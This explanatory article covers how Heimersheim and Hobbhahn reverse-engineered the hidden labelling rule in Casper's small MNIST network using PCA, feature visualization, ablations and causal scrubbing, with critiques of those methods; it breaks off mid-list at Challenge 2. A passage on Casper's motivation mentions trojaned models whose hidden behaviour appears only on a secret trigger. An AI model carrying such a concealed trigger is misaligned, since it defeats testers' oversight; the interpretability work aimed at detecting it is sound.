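# Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution to Casper's first mechanistic interpretability challenge

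## The challenge and what counted as solving it

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, labelled pictures of handwritten digits using a secret rule he had invented, trained a small neural network on those labels, and challenged other researchers to recover the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did so in the spring of 2023 by studying the network's internals. They found that the rule sorts pictures by how far they are from one particular image of a 1. Casper confirmed the answer that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) published in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

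### The pictures and the network

The pictures come from MNIST, a public collection that machine-learning researchers have long used for practice and quick experiments. Its makers remixed handwriting samples that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had gathered from census employees and high-school students. MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. The usual task is to name the digit, which good networks do almost without error. Casper's planted rule instead gives every picture a label of 0 or 1 that does not name the digit. About half of all the pictures belong to class 1, and many of those show a digit other than 1.

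A neural network that does this job takes an image's pixel values as input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer outputs two scores, one for each class, and the higher score decides the label. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over many labelled examples, so that the higher score matches the correct label more often. The units between input and output are called hidden neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given image is its activation.

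Heimersheim listed the layers of Casper's convolutional network. An image first passes through two blocks with the same structure. In each block, a convolution slides small filters over its input and records how well each patch matches them. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Next, during training, dropout sets a random share of the values to zero so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Pooling then shrinks the output by merging neighbouring values. After the second block, 400 numbers remain. A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every neuron, turns them into 200. After one more ReLU, the last layer turns the 200 into the two class scores.

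That final step is simple enough to write down. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the 200-neuron layer, and let $w_{1j}$ and $w_{0j}$ be the weights that connect it to the scores for class 1 and class 0. Researchers call such scores logits, and the logit difference is the score for class 1 minus the score for class 0:

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_{j=1}^{200} (w_{1j} - w_{0j})\,a_j + \text{constant}$$

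The network gives label 1 if the result is positive and label 0 if it is negative. The earlier layers can affect the label only through these 200 activations, so the layer is an obvious place to look for the rule.

Anyone who has the network can read every weight in it, including the 80,000 that connect the 400 numbers to the 200 neurons, but nobody can tell what the weights are for just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Reverse-engineering Casper's network in this sense means finding out which neurons respond to what, and how their responses combine into a label. The account should be definite enough to predict the effect of tampering with a neuron. This differs from black-box testing, in which researchers feed in pictures and observe the labels that come out.

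### Casper's complaint about the field

Casper cared about the difference for safety reasons. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* gives the example of a model with a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger will almost certainly never see the behaviour, but someone who could read the network's internals might find it.

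But Casper doubted that the field was on course to deliver this. He made the case on 17 February 2023 in the sixth post of his twelve-part *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a post about mechanistic work by AI safety researchers. Much of his argument was about how researchers chose what to explain. They picked the network, the task and sometimes the individual neurons, and in the papers he discussed they did not say how they had picked the tasks. A reader could not tell whether a neat result was typical or was the one attempt in many that had worked. Casper thought that some of the published results could amount to p-hacking, the statisticians' term for trying many analyses and reporting the ones that work.

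Casper had a similar worry about the examples inside the papers. Feature visualization generates an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and a well-known 2017 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues showed some strikingly clear examples. Casper compared these with randomly chosen visualizations from a deep layer of another network, which were much harder to make sense of. He also cited an experiment in which Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict how neurons would respond to images. People did better after seeing ordinary pictures that excited the neuron than after seeing generated ones. This criticism has some bearing on Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution, because much of it relied on feature visualization.

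He thought the tasks themselves were too easy because a person could guess how the network might be doing them before looking inside. Engineers use neural networks for problems they cannot write a program for. If a dangerous fault turns up in an advanced system, researchers will probably not have thought of its mechanism in advance. Success on guessable tasks is therefore weak evidence of success in the cases that matter.

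Casper also thought that the hardest part of a mechanistic explanation was guessing the right hypothesis. He compared it to writing a program from examples of its behaviour, a notoriously difficult problem in computer science. Researchers had got around the problem by having human experts study very small networks, but the supply of expert time does not grow with the size of the models. He argued that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritize. One commenter thought that this set the bar slightly too high, because human insight is useful and it would be enough if the human labour grew much more slowly than the network did.

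Finally, he held that the research had not produced tools that could compete with other methods on problems engineers have. He gave little weight to finding a part of a network that seems to perform some task, because other researchers had shown that one can get a subnetwork to perform a task by deleting whatever does not help with it. He granted that the better papers were convincing. He said that a study of curve-detecting neurons by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, and one by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, left little doubt about how those networks worked. He objected to how much of the field's effort went into such work and how little of it anyone had tested against a practical standard.

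Planting a rule addresses part of this complaint. When one person writes the rule and another has to find it, the solver cannot switch to an easier task. The solver's explanation can also be checked against the correct answer instead of being judged by how plausible it sounds. Casper wanted more tests in which a researcher replaces a working network with a simpler program that does the same thing, and recovering a secret labelling program is a small test of that kind. To his knowledge, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of how a network solves a task that the explainers had not chosen themselves.

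When Casper set the challenge, he said that the network was tiny and the problem was a toy. Solving it would still rely on guesses by human experts. He presented the challenge as a minimum requirement, arguing that an approach that failed it would be unlikely to do much for the safety of highly capable systems. By that reasoning, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because a method could pass and still be useless on a network a million times larger.

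### What Casper gave the solvers, and what he asked for

Casper posted the two-part challenge on 18 February 2023, the day after his critique. Challenge 1 was the image network, and Challenge 2 was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later explained how the transformer works without recovering its rule.

For Challenge 1 he had made up a nonlinear rule that gives about half of all MNIST images the label 0 and the other half the label 1. Nonlinear here means that no weighted sum of the pixels with a single cut-off will reproduce the labels. He trained the network on 50,000 of the images, published it and added four hints:

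1. The labels are binary.
2. The network reaches 95.58% accuracy on the test set.
3. One sentence is enough to describe the rule in words.
4. A picture "may be helpful". It shows a handwritten 1, and it is the clue image around which he had built the rule (he later regretted giving it away).

The solvers could download all the MNIST images but did not have the true labels, so they had to get the network's accuracy from Casper. Accuracy is the share of images on which the network gives the same label as the planted rule. The solvers could themselves measure agreement, the share of images on which a proposed rule gives the same label as the network.

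Casper's exact program would have matched the network on 95.58% of the 10,000 test images and contradicted it on the other 442, with nothing to show that the network was wrong on those 442. Another rule might have agreed with the network slightly more often only because it copied some of the network's errors. Past a certain point, then, a solver could not use higher agreement to determine which rule was right. Evidence about the mechanism could help, and so could asking Casper.

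Casper expected people to object that it was unfair to ask for the rule inside a network that had never fully learned it. He replied that he had more or less intended this difficulty. After long training, some small networks switch fairly suddenly from memorizing their examples to a general method that works on new ones, which researchers call grokking. Several of the field's best-known explanations concern networks of this kind. The models engineers work with seldom settle on such a clean method, and Casper wanted his test to resemble them in this respect. He neither promised nor believed that the network was perfect even on its own training images.

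To win, a solver had to send Casper the program that generates the labels and a mechanistic explanation of the network, with evidence for the explanation such as a notebook of runnable code. A table of correct labels was not enough. Casper would decide whether a submission met the standard, possibly together with Nanda.

When a reader asked whether older techniques were allowed, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, Casper answered that any interpretability tool was fine. A solver could even discover the rule without looking inside the network and then use it as a guide to the mechanism. This was sensible, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere as long as it survives testing. But it makes the challenge a weaker measure of mechanistic methods in particular, because a correct rule didn't prove that anyone had read it out of the weights. The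 explanation had to show that.

### The hackathon, the solvers and the prize

Heimersheim has a PhD in astronomy from Cambridge and, according to FAR.AI's profile page *Stefan Heimersheim*, did interpretability research at Apollo Research and FAR.AI before moving to Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn was finishing a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen and in May 2023 co-founded Apollo Research as its chief executive; the company now evaluates AI developers' models before release, as Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes. Heimersheim and Casper later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

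Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both challenges over a weekend in April 2023 at an Alignment Jam, one of a series of research hackathons organized by Apart Research, whose newsletter called this one the "interpretability hackathon 2.0". They submitted an early version when the event closed. In their write-up of the second challenge, they estimated that the basic solution to each problem took about 24 working hours, and that Heimersheim spent a couple more days running further tests and writing up the results. They found the rule for Challenge 1 at the hackathon, but the most rigorous evidence for the mechanism came from the later tests. These included interventions on neurons and causal scrubbing, in which the experimenter swaps activations between pictures wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

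According to GreaterWrong's *Alignment Jam* page, the solution to Challenge 1 appeared on 9 May 2023, eighty days after Casper set the challenge, and the post on Challenge 2 on 25 May. Casper's retrospective followed on 8 June.

Casper had promised the winners public praise on Twitter, help with writing up their work and a donation to charity. In February he wrote that he would give $500 and Nanda $250 for each challenge, a total of $1,500 for the two challenges. In June he recalled Nanda's offer as $500 per challenge but stated the same total. At the winners' request, he and Nanda donated the $1,500 to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people who wanted to work on AI safety.

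## Finding the labelling rule inside the network

In the Challenge 2 instalment of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called themselves "two somewhat experienced researchers" and did not say whether their estimate of 24 working hours per challenge combines both people's hours. It probably does, because two challenges at 24 hours each would otherwise fill a whole weekend without sleep, though some of the work on Challenge 2 may have come later. They also warned that they had written up their solutions with hindsight and left out wrong turns and techniques that had not helped, although the Challenge 1 instalment keeps a few dead ends.

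### Flattening 200 neurons into a picture

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backwards from the output. The sign of the difference between the two logits decides the label, so they analysed that difference rather than each logit separately. For each neuron in the 200-neuron layer, the difference between its weights to the two logits showed how strongly it influenced the label, and in which direction.

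Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next needed to see what the 200 activations had in common across tens of thousands of images. If each image's 200 activations are the coordinates of a point in a 200-dimensional space, the whole dataset forms a cloud of points. No one can view 200 dimensions directly, so they flattened the cloud with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first component, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component is a weighted mixture of the original 200 activations. Plotting every point by its first two components keeps as much of the spread as a flat picture can.

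In Casper's network, the first two principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot could show most of the variation in the layer's activations. If the 200 neurons had varied equally and independently, any two directions would have accounted for only 1%.

Almost all the points lay along two straight lines that met at a corner, forming a V. When the solvers coloured each point by the network's label, the class 0 images lay around the corner and the class 1 images lay further out along both arms. The first component gave an image's position from left to right, with the corner at about -2. The second gave its height above the corner and nearly separated the classes by itself. Principal component analysis does not use the labels, so the method did not force the pattern to match them.

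From this, the solvers could already see that the planted rule put two different sorts of image in class 1, with class 0 between them. Since the arms mattered more than the components, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted a line to each arm with a quick linear regression and used those two directions in the next steps. They also drew the logit difference on the plot as an arrow, which ran vertically, as they had expected, between the corner and the open end of the V.

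### What excites the neurons

The solvers used feature visualization to learn what the two sorts of image were. Chris Olah and colleagues explain the procedure in *Feature Visualization* (2017), the paper whose examples Casper had compared with randomly chosen ones. A program starts from an image of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the activation of a chosen neuron. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps many times. The target can also be a combination of neurons, such as one arm of the V.

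Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried combinations, generating images for the logit difference, the two components and the two arms, but found the results hard to interpret. The logit difference was probably a bad target, because both sorts of class 1 image raise it. The two sorts turned out to be near opposites, so optimizing an image for both pushes its pixels in conflicting directions.

They then generated an image for each of the 200 neurons separately, and two shapes kept appearing, a 1 and the same 1 with light and dark reversed. The 1s had stripes across them, which may have come from the method rather than from anything the neurons detect. Olah and colleagues warn that optimized images tend to fill with fine, noisy patterns, and they attribute these partly to pooling, which Casper's network uses twice.

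Such images are weak evidence on their own, because an optimized image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron, and some neurons respond to an odd mixture. *Feature Visualization* describes one such neuron in GoogLeNet, a much larger image network. It responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. So it mattered that the solvers could check the shapes against the V. They looked at how much each neuron contributed to the two components and found that most of the contribution came from a few neurons, the same ones that had produced the 1s and the negative 1s.

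The match extended to the plot's two arms. Neurons that moved an image towards the upper right had 1-shaped visualizations, and neurons that moved it towards the upper left had negative versions of that shape. The solvers displayed the 15 strongest neurons of each group. The plot came from the network's responses to real handwriting, while the visualizations came from noise. The two methods could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is better evidence than clear pictures alone would have been.

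Kola Ayonrinde pointed out another regularity to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. Every important neuron pushed the label towards class 1, although one would expect a two-class network to have some neurons that raise the score for each class. They took this as a sign that the network had no particular representation of class 0 and assigned that label by default to images that activated neither group of neurons.

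### The clue image and its negative

Casper's hint was an obvious thing to try once the solvers had seen the 1-shaped neurons. The clue is image number 6 in the MNIST dataset, so they could find its point on the plot, at the very tip of the right arm. A solver without the hint could have found the same image by looking for the point furthest out, but would have had less reason to think that the whole rule depended on it.

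The image at the tip of the left arm was number 22752, a handwritten 0. The solvers asked whether the left arm might measure resemblance to a particular 0 if the right arm measured resemblance to a particular 1, but the idea did not produce anything useful.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn went back to the visualizations, where the neurons for the left arm looked like negative 1s. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background. If the clue image is stored with 0 for black and 1 for white, subtracting each pixel from 1 gives the anti-1, a bright square with a dark stroke down it, which doesn't appear in MNIST. When they ran the anti-1 through the network, its point lined up with the left arm.

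The anti-1 excited the same combination of neurons as the real images on the left arm, only more strongly. This shared direction is more informative than the size of the activations, because large activations would not be surprising from an image with far more bright pixels than any handwritten digit.

### From two templates to a formula

The solvers could now say in words that an image belongs to class 1 if it is similar enough to the clue image or to the anti-1, but they needed a program to win. They subtracted an image's similarity to the anti-1 from its similarity to the clue image, and tried different definitions of similarity.

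To judge each candidate formula, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first drew a histogram of its values, coloured by the network's labels, to see whether the classes separated cleanly. They then plotted the values against the first principal component to see how closely the two were related. The histogram was closer to what Casper had asked for, but it reduced each image to a right or wrong label. The second plot showed how closely a candidate matched the quantity inside the network, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the formula had helped.

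The definition that worked best was a dot product, in which one multiplies each pixel of the image by the matching pixel of the template and adds up the products. Write $x_i$ for the pixels of an image and $c_i$ for those of the clue image. The difference between the two similarities is then

$$\sum_i x_i c_i - \sum_i x_i (1 - c_i) = 2 \sum_i x_i (c_i - 0.5)$$

The factor of 2 makes no difference to the order of the images. Dropping it leaves the similarity score:

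$$S = \sum_i x_i (c_i - 0.5)$$

Ink on the clue's stroke raises the score, ink anywhere else lowers it, and a pixel without ink adds nothing. The recovered rule gives an image label 0 if

$$-17305 < S < -7762$$

and label 1 otherwise. About 17,000 images score above this band, about 14,000 below it and about 29,000 inside it. The total matches MNIST's 60,000 training images, and slightly more than half of them belong to class 1, as Casper had indicated. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so most of the 17,000 images nearest to the clue cannot be 1s. (In the summary at the top of the Challenge 1 instalment of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers once wrote "class 0" where they meant class 1, and the sentence assigns every image to class 0. The formula and the rest of the text are consistent.)

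The rule agrees with the network 96.2% of the time. The network's accuracy on the test set was only 95.58%, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought its mistakes could plausibly explain the remaining 3.8%. They did not expect to find a better simple rule.

Casper had worried about practices like trying formulas until one fits, but the danger here was small. Once the solvers had settled on the clue image and the dot product, they could adjust only two numbers, the ends of the band, to match tens of thousands of labels. A rule with so little freedom is unlikely to reach 96.2% by luck, though it could still have been similar to the planted rule without being identical.

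The formula also makes sense of the V. Class 1 lies at both ends of the similarity score, and the last layer can only add up weighted activations and compare the total with zero. No single cut-off on the score would separate the ends from the middle. Two groups of detector neurons get around this. In simplified form, with positive constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx \alpha \max(0,\, S - h) + \beta \max(0,\, l - S) - \gamma$$

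$h$ is the score above which the "1" detectors start to respond, and $l$ is the lower score below which the "anti-1" detectors do. For an image that scores between $l$ and $h$, both terms are zero, and the constant $-\gamma$ produces label 0. When the score is far enough above $h$ or below $l$, one of the terms exceeds $\gamma$ and the label changes to 1. The graph of this function is a V with a flat bottom. The formula is only a sketch of the last step, since the solvers' explanation begins at the 200-neuron layer and does not cover how the convolutions compute the resemblance.

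### The rule Casper had written

Casper's planted rule used the L1 distance between an image and the clue image, with no negative image and no multiplication. It gives label 1 to images at a small or large distance and label 0 to images at a medium distance. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels.

The two rules look different but are almost the same. Suppose that all pixels run from 0 to 1. Where the clue pixel $c$ is 0, the difference between it and the image pixel $x$ is just $x$. Where $c$ is 1, the difference is $1 - x$. A single expression covers both cases:

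$$|x - c| = c + x - 2cx = c - 2x(c - 0.5)$$

Adding this up over all the pixels gives the L1 distance $D$:

$$D = \sum_i c_i - 2S$$

The first term is the total ink in the clue image, so it is the same for every image we compare with the clue. A higher similarity score therefore means a shorter distance, and a band of intermediate scores corresponds to a band of intermediate distances.

The expression is also exact when the image pixel is 0 or 1 and the clue pixel is grey. It is wrong only where both are grey, when it overstates the difference by $2\min(x,c)\,(1-\max(x,c))$. This error peaks at 0.5, when both pixels are exactly half-bright. Most grey pixels in MNIST lie along the edges of strokes, so the error occurs mainly where a stroke edge in the image overlaps one in the clue.

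A grid of 3 by 3 pixels is enough to see how this works. Let the clue be a filled middle column, so that its total ink is 3, and compare four images with it:

| Image | Similarity score | L1 distance from the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Middle column (the clue itself) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Middle row | -0.5 | 4 |
| Outer ring | -2 | 7 |
| Two outer columns (the anti-1) | -3 | 9 |

The outer ring has eight pixels. Two lie on the clue's column and add 0.5 each, and the other six subtract 0.5 each, for a score of -2. The ring's distance from the clue is 7 because it has six pixels that the clue lacks and is missing the clue's centre pixel. The formula also gives 3 - 2 × (-2) = 7. If a planted rule on this grid assigned label 0 to distances between 3 and 5, the row would get label 0, while the column and the ring would get label 1.

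The ring is a tiny 0, which may explain why image 22752 had misled the solvers. A handwritten 0 has ink around the place where the stroke of a 1 would go and none in the middle, so it is one of the digits furthest from the clue. But the planted rule contains no template of a 0. The anti-1 is the extreme case, with every pixel off the clue's stroke filled and every pixel on it blank. No real digit comes close to that, so for handwriting, resembling the anti-1 just means having a lot of ink away from the clue's stroke.

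An image gets label 0 if its ink off the clue's stroke exceeds its ink on the stroke by "a lot", which means roughly 61 to 136 fully bright pixels. This range comes from the solvers' thresholds. One of them, -17305, implies that they left the image pixels on the usual scale of 0 to 255 while the clue's ran from 0 to 1, because an image of 784 pixels on the 0 to 1 scale could not score below -392. Dividing by 255 turns the thresholds into about -67.9 and -30.4. In terms of distance, class 0 begins about 61 units beyond the clue's total ink and ends about 136 units beyond it, where one unit is one fully bright pixel.

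A digit drawn with very little ink cannot have much of it in the wrong place, so the recovered rule counts it as close to the clue whatever its shape. Even a blank image, which scores 0, gets label 1. Label 1 therefore depends less on looking like a 1 than the name suggests. The same is true of Casper's version, in which a blank image's distance from the clue is only the size of the clue's own stroke.

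The two formulas rank images in almost the same order, so the solvers could hardly have told from the network's labels which one Casper had used. The few images on which the formulas differ lie near the edges of the class 0 band, where a network that mislabels more than 4% of test images is unreliable.

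## Testing the explanation by altering the network's activations

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, but a formula can predict a network's labels without describing how the network produces them. To test whether the network used two groups of detector neurons to reach its labels, they had to change activations inside it and check whether the labels changed as they predicted.

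*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* claims that, of the layer's 200 neurons, 48 are "1" detectors, 31 are "anti-1" detectors and the other 121 are useless. Because both groups of detectors push towards class 1 and label 0 is the default, switching off either group should move images only from class 1 to class 0. It should also affect only the images on that group's side of the similarity score.

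### Setting neurons to zero

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried zero ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with 0. They expected this to switch the detectors off, because a neuron that responds to one pattern should output nothing when that pattern is absent. But when they zeroed the "anti-1" detectors, the network put almost all the images in class 1, the opposite of what they had predicted.

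They traced the problem with direct logit attribution, which divides the logit difference among the neurons that produce it. In the last layer, this only means grouping the terms of the sum:

$$\text{logit difference} = G_{1} + G_{\text{anti-1}} + R$$

$G_1$ is the total contribution of the "1" detectors, $G_{\text{anti-1}}$ is that of the "anti-1" detectors, and $R$ covers the useless neurons and the constant.

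The solvers plotted the contributions of the two groups for a random sample of images. Most images excited one group or neither, as the two arms of the V had suggested. When the solvers split the dataset in two by similarity score, only the expected group responded in each part. The chart also showed that the "anti-1" detectors made a negative contribution, rather than none, on images that did not excite them.

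An example with invented numbers shows why this ruined the test. Suppose that for an ordinary class 0 image $G_1$ is 0, $G_{\text{anti-1}}$ is -3 and $R$ is 1. The sum is -2, so the label is 0. Zeroing the "anti-1" detectors changes the -3 to 0, which raises the sum to 1 and changes the label to 1. The ablation has removed a push towards class 0 that these neurons supply at rest.

Heimersheim's list of layers doesn't fit this result, because it has a ReLU between these neurons and the class scores. A ReLU turns any negative input into zero, so zeroing a neuron that rested below zero would have no effect. The write-up does not address the discrepancy. Perhaps the network's code leaves that ReLU out, or the solvers' calculation bypassed it.

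### Setting neurons to their minimum

The solvers then replaced each detector's activation with its lowest value across all images in the dataset, which they treated as its level when it detected nothing. This time, removing either group lowered the logit difference, as they had predicted.

Removing each group of detectors also mainly affected the images that group was expected to detect. Among images closer to the anti-1, removing the "anti-1" detectors cut agreement with the original network to about 50%, while removing the "1" detectors barely changed it. Among images closer to the clue image, the results were reversed. Removing both groups ruined performance on both sets of images.

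Setting dozens of neurons to their minimum at once may produce a combination of activations that no real image would. But if this had disrupted the network generally, it should also have done worse on the images on the other side.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described 50% as random chance, but the altered network's outputs were probably not random. According to their explanation, removing the relevant group should make the network assign every image on that side to class 0. About half of those images already had that label.

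The sizes of the three groups of images support this reading. If the solvers' dividing line split the 29,000 images in the class 0 band equally, 14,500 would join the 17,000 above the band and 14,500 would join the 14,000 below it. A network that always answered 0 would then match the rule on 14,500 of 31,500 images (46%) on the clue image's side and 14,500 of 28,500 (51%) on the other. Both figures are close to what the solvers found. If this inference is right, the result fits the explanation better than random guessing would, because only the class 1 images lost their labels. Counting the changed labels separately for each class would show whether it is right.

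### Swapping activations between images

The ablations showed that each group mattered on its own side, but not that the detectors' activations followed the similarity score or that the other 121 neurons were useless. Heimersheim used a stricter test, the method from *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes a hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and the third is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. The full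 procedure works backward from the output to the input, choosing replacements at random and making as many permitted swaps as possible at once. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

Swapping activations between inputs avoids the problem that the solvers had with zeroing them. Redwood Research argued that calling a neuron irrelevant means that its activation carries no useful information about the current input. Zeroing the neuron instead tests whether the network would work equally well without it. Using an activation from another input keeps the neuron within its usual range and breaks only its connection with the current input.

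For Casper's network, the similarity score determined which swaps were allowed. In the table, "band" means the range of scores that the recovered rule labels 0.

| Neurons | Image scores below the band | Image scores inside the band | Image scores above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 "1" detectors | Swap with any image below or inside the band | Swap with any image below or inside the band | Swap only with an image that has a similar score |
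| 31 "anti-1" detectors | Swap only with an image that has a similar score | Swap with any image inside or above the band | Swap with any image inside or above the band |
| 121 useless neurons | Swap with any image | Swap with any image | Swap with any image |

The solvers made all these swaps at once and counted how many of the network's labels stayed the same. They varied how close two scores had to be to count as similar, using tolerances from 0.01% to 10%. Agreement was 93 to 94% for the tighter tolerances and fell below 93% only when the tolerance exceeded 1%. Casper later called this test the most compelling evidence in the solution.

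The original method would not have allowed the approximate swaps, because it requires two inputs to have exactly the same value under the hypothesis, and few images have the same similarity score. Redwood Research listed this as a limitation and had experimented with a looser version. Trying a range of tolerances was a sensible solution, because it showed that the result depended little on which tolerance was used.

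### How good is 94%?

A network that gave random labels would agree with the original about half the time, so agreement of 93 to 94% is 86 to 88% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Redwood Research used a scale that also starts from chance, with 0% for shuffled labels and 100% for the untouched network. Its explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced scored between 72% and 88%, with the lowest score for the most detailed version. For induction heads, which help language models continue repeated sequences, the first explanation it tested scored 35% and a refined version scored 86%.

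The solvers' result looks respectable beside these, but their measure was easier to score well on. Redwood measured loss, a penalty that also depends on how confident the network is in the right answer. The solvers counted a label as preserved if the logit difference kept its sign, even if a swap changed its size a great deal. A developer of causal scrubbing later admitted, in a comment on the original post, that they were unsure what the method's percentages meant. They added that scores of about 95% would have made it tempting to call an explanation basically correct.

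Causal scrubbing is still demanding to apply to larger networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that are easier to interpret because most of their weights are zero, but the explanations still did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early results, one of its two conditions was already much harder to satisfy than an ablation test that replaces activations with their average.

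Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took their result to mean that about 6% of the network's behaviour was incompatible with their hypothesis. Loose matching of scores does not explain this gap, since it remained when they tightened the tolerance from 1% to 0.01%. They had attributed a similar gap between their labelling rule and the network to the network's errors. That is plausible, but they did not show that the images on which the two disagree are the ones that the network mislabels. Anyone could now check this against Casper's published rule.

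Even if the images matched, the explanation of the mechanism would be incomplete. The network computes its wrong labels with the same weights as its right ones, so a full explanation would also predict which images it gets wrong. Network error is a good reason for a rule meant to recover Casper's program to differ from the network's labels, but it is a weaker reason when the goal is to explain what the network does.

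### What passing the test can prove

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), a criticism of the method, about six weeks before the solution appeared. They built small artificial programs whose workings they knew and checked whether causal scrubbing could tell true hypotheses from false ones. It often could. When they tested 24 claims about the order in which a program added four digits, those that got more of the computation wrong received worse scores. However, the method also accepted some false hypotheses.

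In one example, a program receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ. It always outputs the first bit instead, so it is right half the time. A researcher wrongly claims that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing then keeps the second bit fixed and draws the first at random. The program does better on some inputs and worse on others, but it is still right half the time, so its average error stays the same and the false claim gets a perfect score.

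This could not have happened in the solvers' test. They compared each image's label before and after the swaps, so every changed label counted against their explanation. The false claim about the two bits would have scored only 50% by their measure.

A developer of causal scrubbing replied in the comments that "False hypotheses can make true predictions". On this view, scrubbing derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one does not prove it. The developer suggested a stricter version that would use whichever permitted swaps made the hypothesis look worst. One of the critics agreed that this would probably catch their main examples.

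Scheurer and colleagues' second criticism is that causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same thing if the hypothesis treats the whole computation as a single step. This criticism does apply here, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's hypothesis treats everything between the pixels and the 200 neurons, including both convolutional blocks, as one step. Any process that produced the same activations would have passed equally well, even if it behaved differently on images unlike those in MNIST.

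The test also leaves some doubt about what the detectors measure. Redwood Research warned that when two features are highly correlated in the data, the method will not reveal the mistake if a researcher takes a detector of one for a detector of the other. The similarity score and Casper's L1 distance are highly correlated, so the detectors might measure either one, or some third quantity.

Stricter scores might not remove such doubts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation in terms of logic gates. They found incompatible explanations that passed strict causal tests perfectly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had three kinds of evidence for dividing neurons into two groups: the V-shaped plot, the feature visualizations and the ablations.

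## What Casper and the solvers concluded about the tools

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn credited their solution mostly to principal component analysis and feature visualization. They wrote in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* that the interventions and causal scrubbing clarified their understanding and corrected "slight misconceptions". They did not list the misconceptions, but one was presumably their belief that the "anti-1" detectors output nothing at rest, which had ruined their first ablation.

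A researcher can use principal component analysis and feature visualization without a hypothesis, whereas causal scrubbing needs one to test. Casper had argued that guessing the right hypothesis is the hardest part of a mechanistic explanation. If so, the two exploratory tools helped with the hardest part, though two people still had to work out what the plots meant. The solvers also avoided the selective use of feature visualization that Casper had criticized by generating an image for each of the 200 neurons.

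A month later, Casper called the first challenge a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing. He was struck that the network had developed a coherent, easily explained solution even though nobody had selected it for that. The solutions to both challenges came sooner and were better than he had expected. He added that both challenges were "completely toy".

Casper's choice of rule may have helped Heimersheim and Hobbhahn win. The rule fits in one sentence and suits a neural network unusually well, though he did not pick the network for being easy to explain. Distance from a fixed image is almost a weighted sum of pixels, and a network's layers compute weighted sums anyway, so the network only had to add two cut-offs.

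### How much the clue image gave away

Casper regretted giving the clue image, because it had allowed one person to find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue, but nobody tested this. Their account of the detector neurons is therefore better evidence for the tools than their discovery of the rule, since nobody could have worked out that account from the labels.

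Some evidence supports him. The 1-shaped visualizations came from the network, not the hint, and the clue image was the real image furthest along the right arm of the V. But the solvers had seen a picture of a 1 before they looked at the visualizations, and people can more easily make out a 1 among stripes when they expect it. Without the hint, the solvers might also have settled on an average 1 as their template, which could have matched many of the labels without being Casper's rule. An easy test would be a new network with a different planted image and no hint.

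Casper did not think the challenges had been too easy, since several other people who tried one or both had told him they were stuck. He did not say how many people tried or how long they spent. A solver who posts as RGRGRG had got as far as guessing that one class was images that slanted slightly from top left to bottom right. Slant affects how far a digit is from a particular handwritten 1, so the guess may have reflected a side effect of the rule. After reading only the first paragraph of the published summary, RGRGRG was extremely confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn were right. Their answer to the second challenge did not persuade RGRGRG in the same way.

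### The second challenge

The network in Challenge 2 was a one-layer transformer. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, $x$ and $y$, and outputs 0 or 1. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so all the labels fit into one square picture, and Casper showed the solvers this picture for both the true labels and the network's. The two matched on 98.6% of pairs. What the solvers lacked was the program behind the true labels, which Casper later published. It keeps a running total that starts at 0:

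1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
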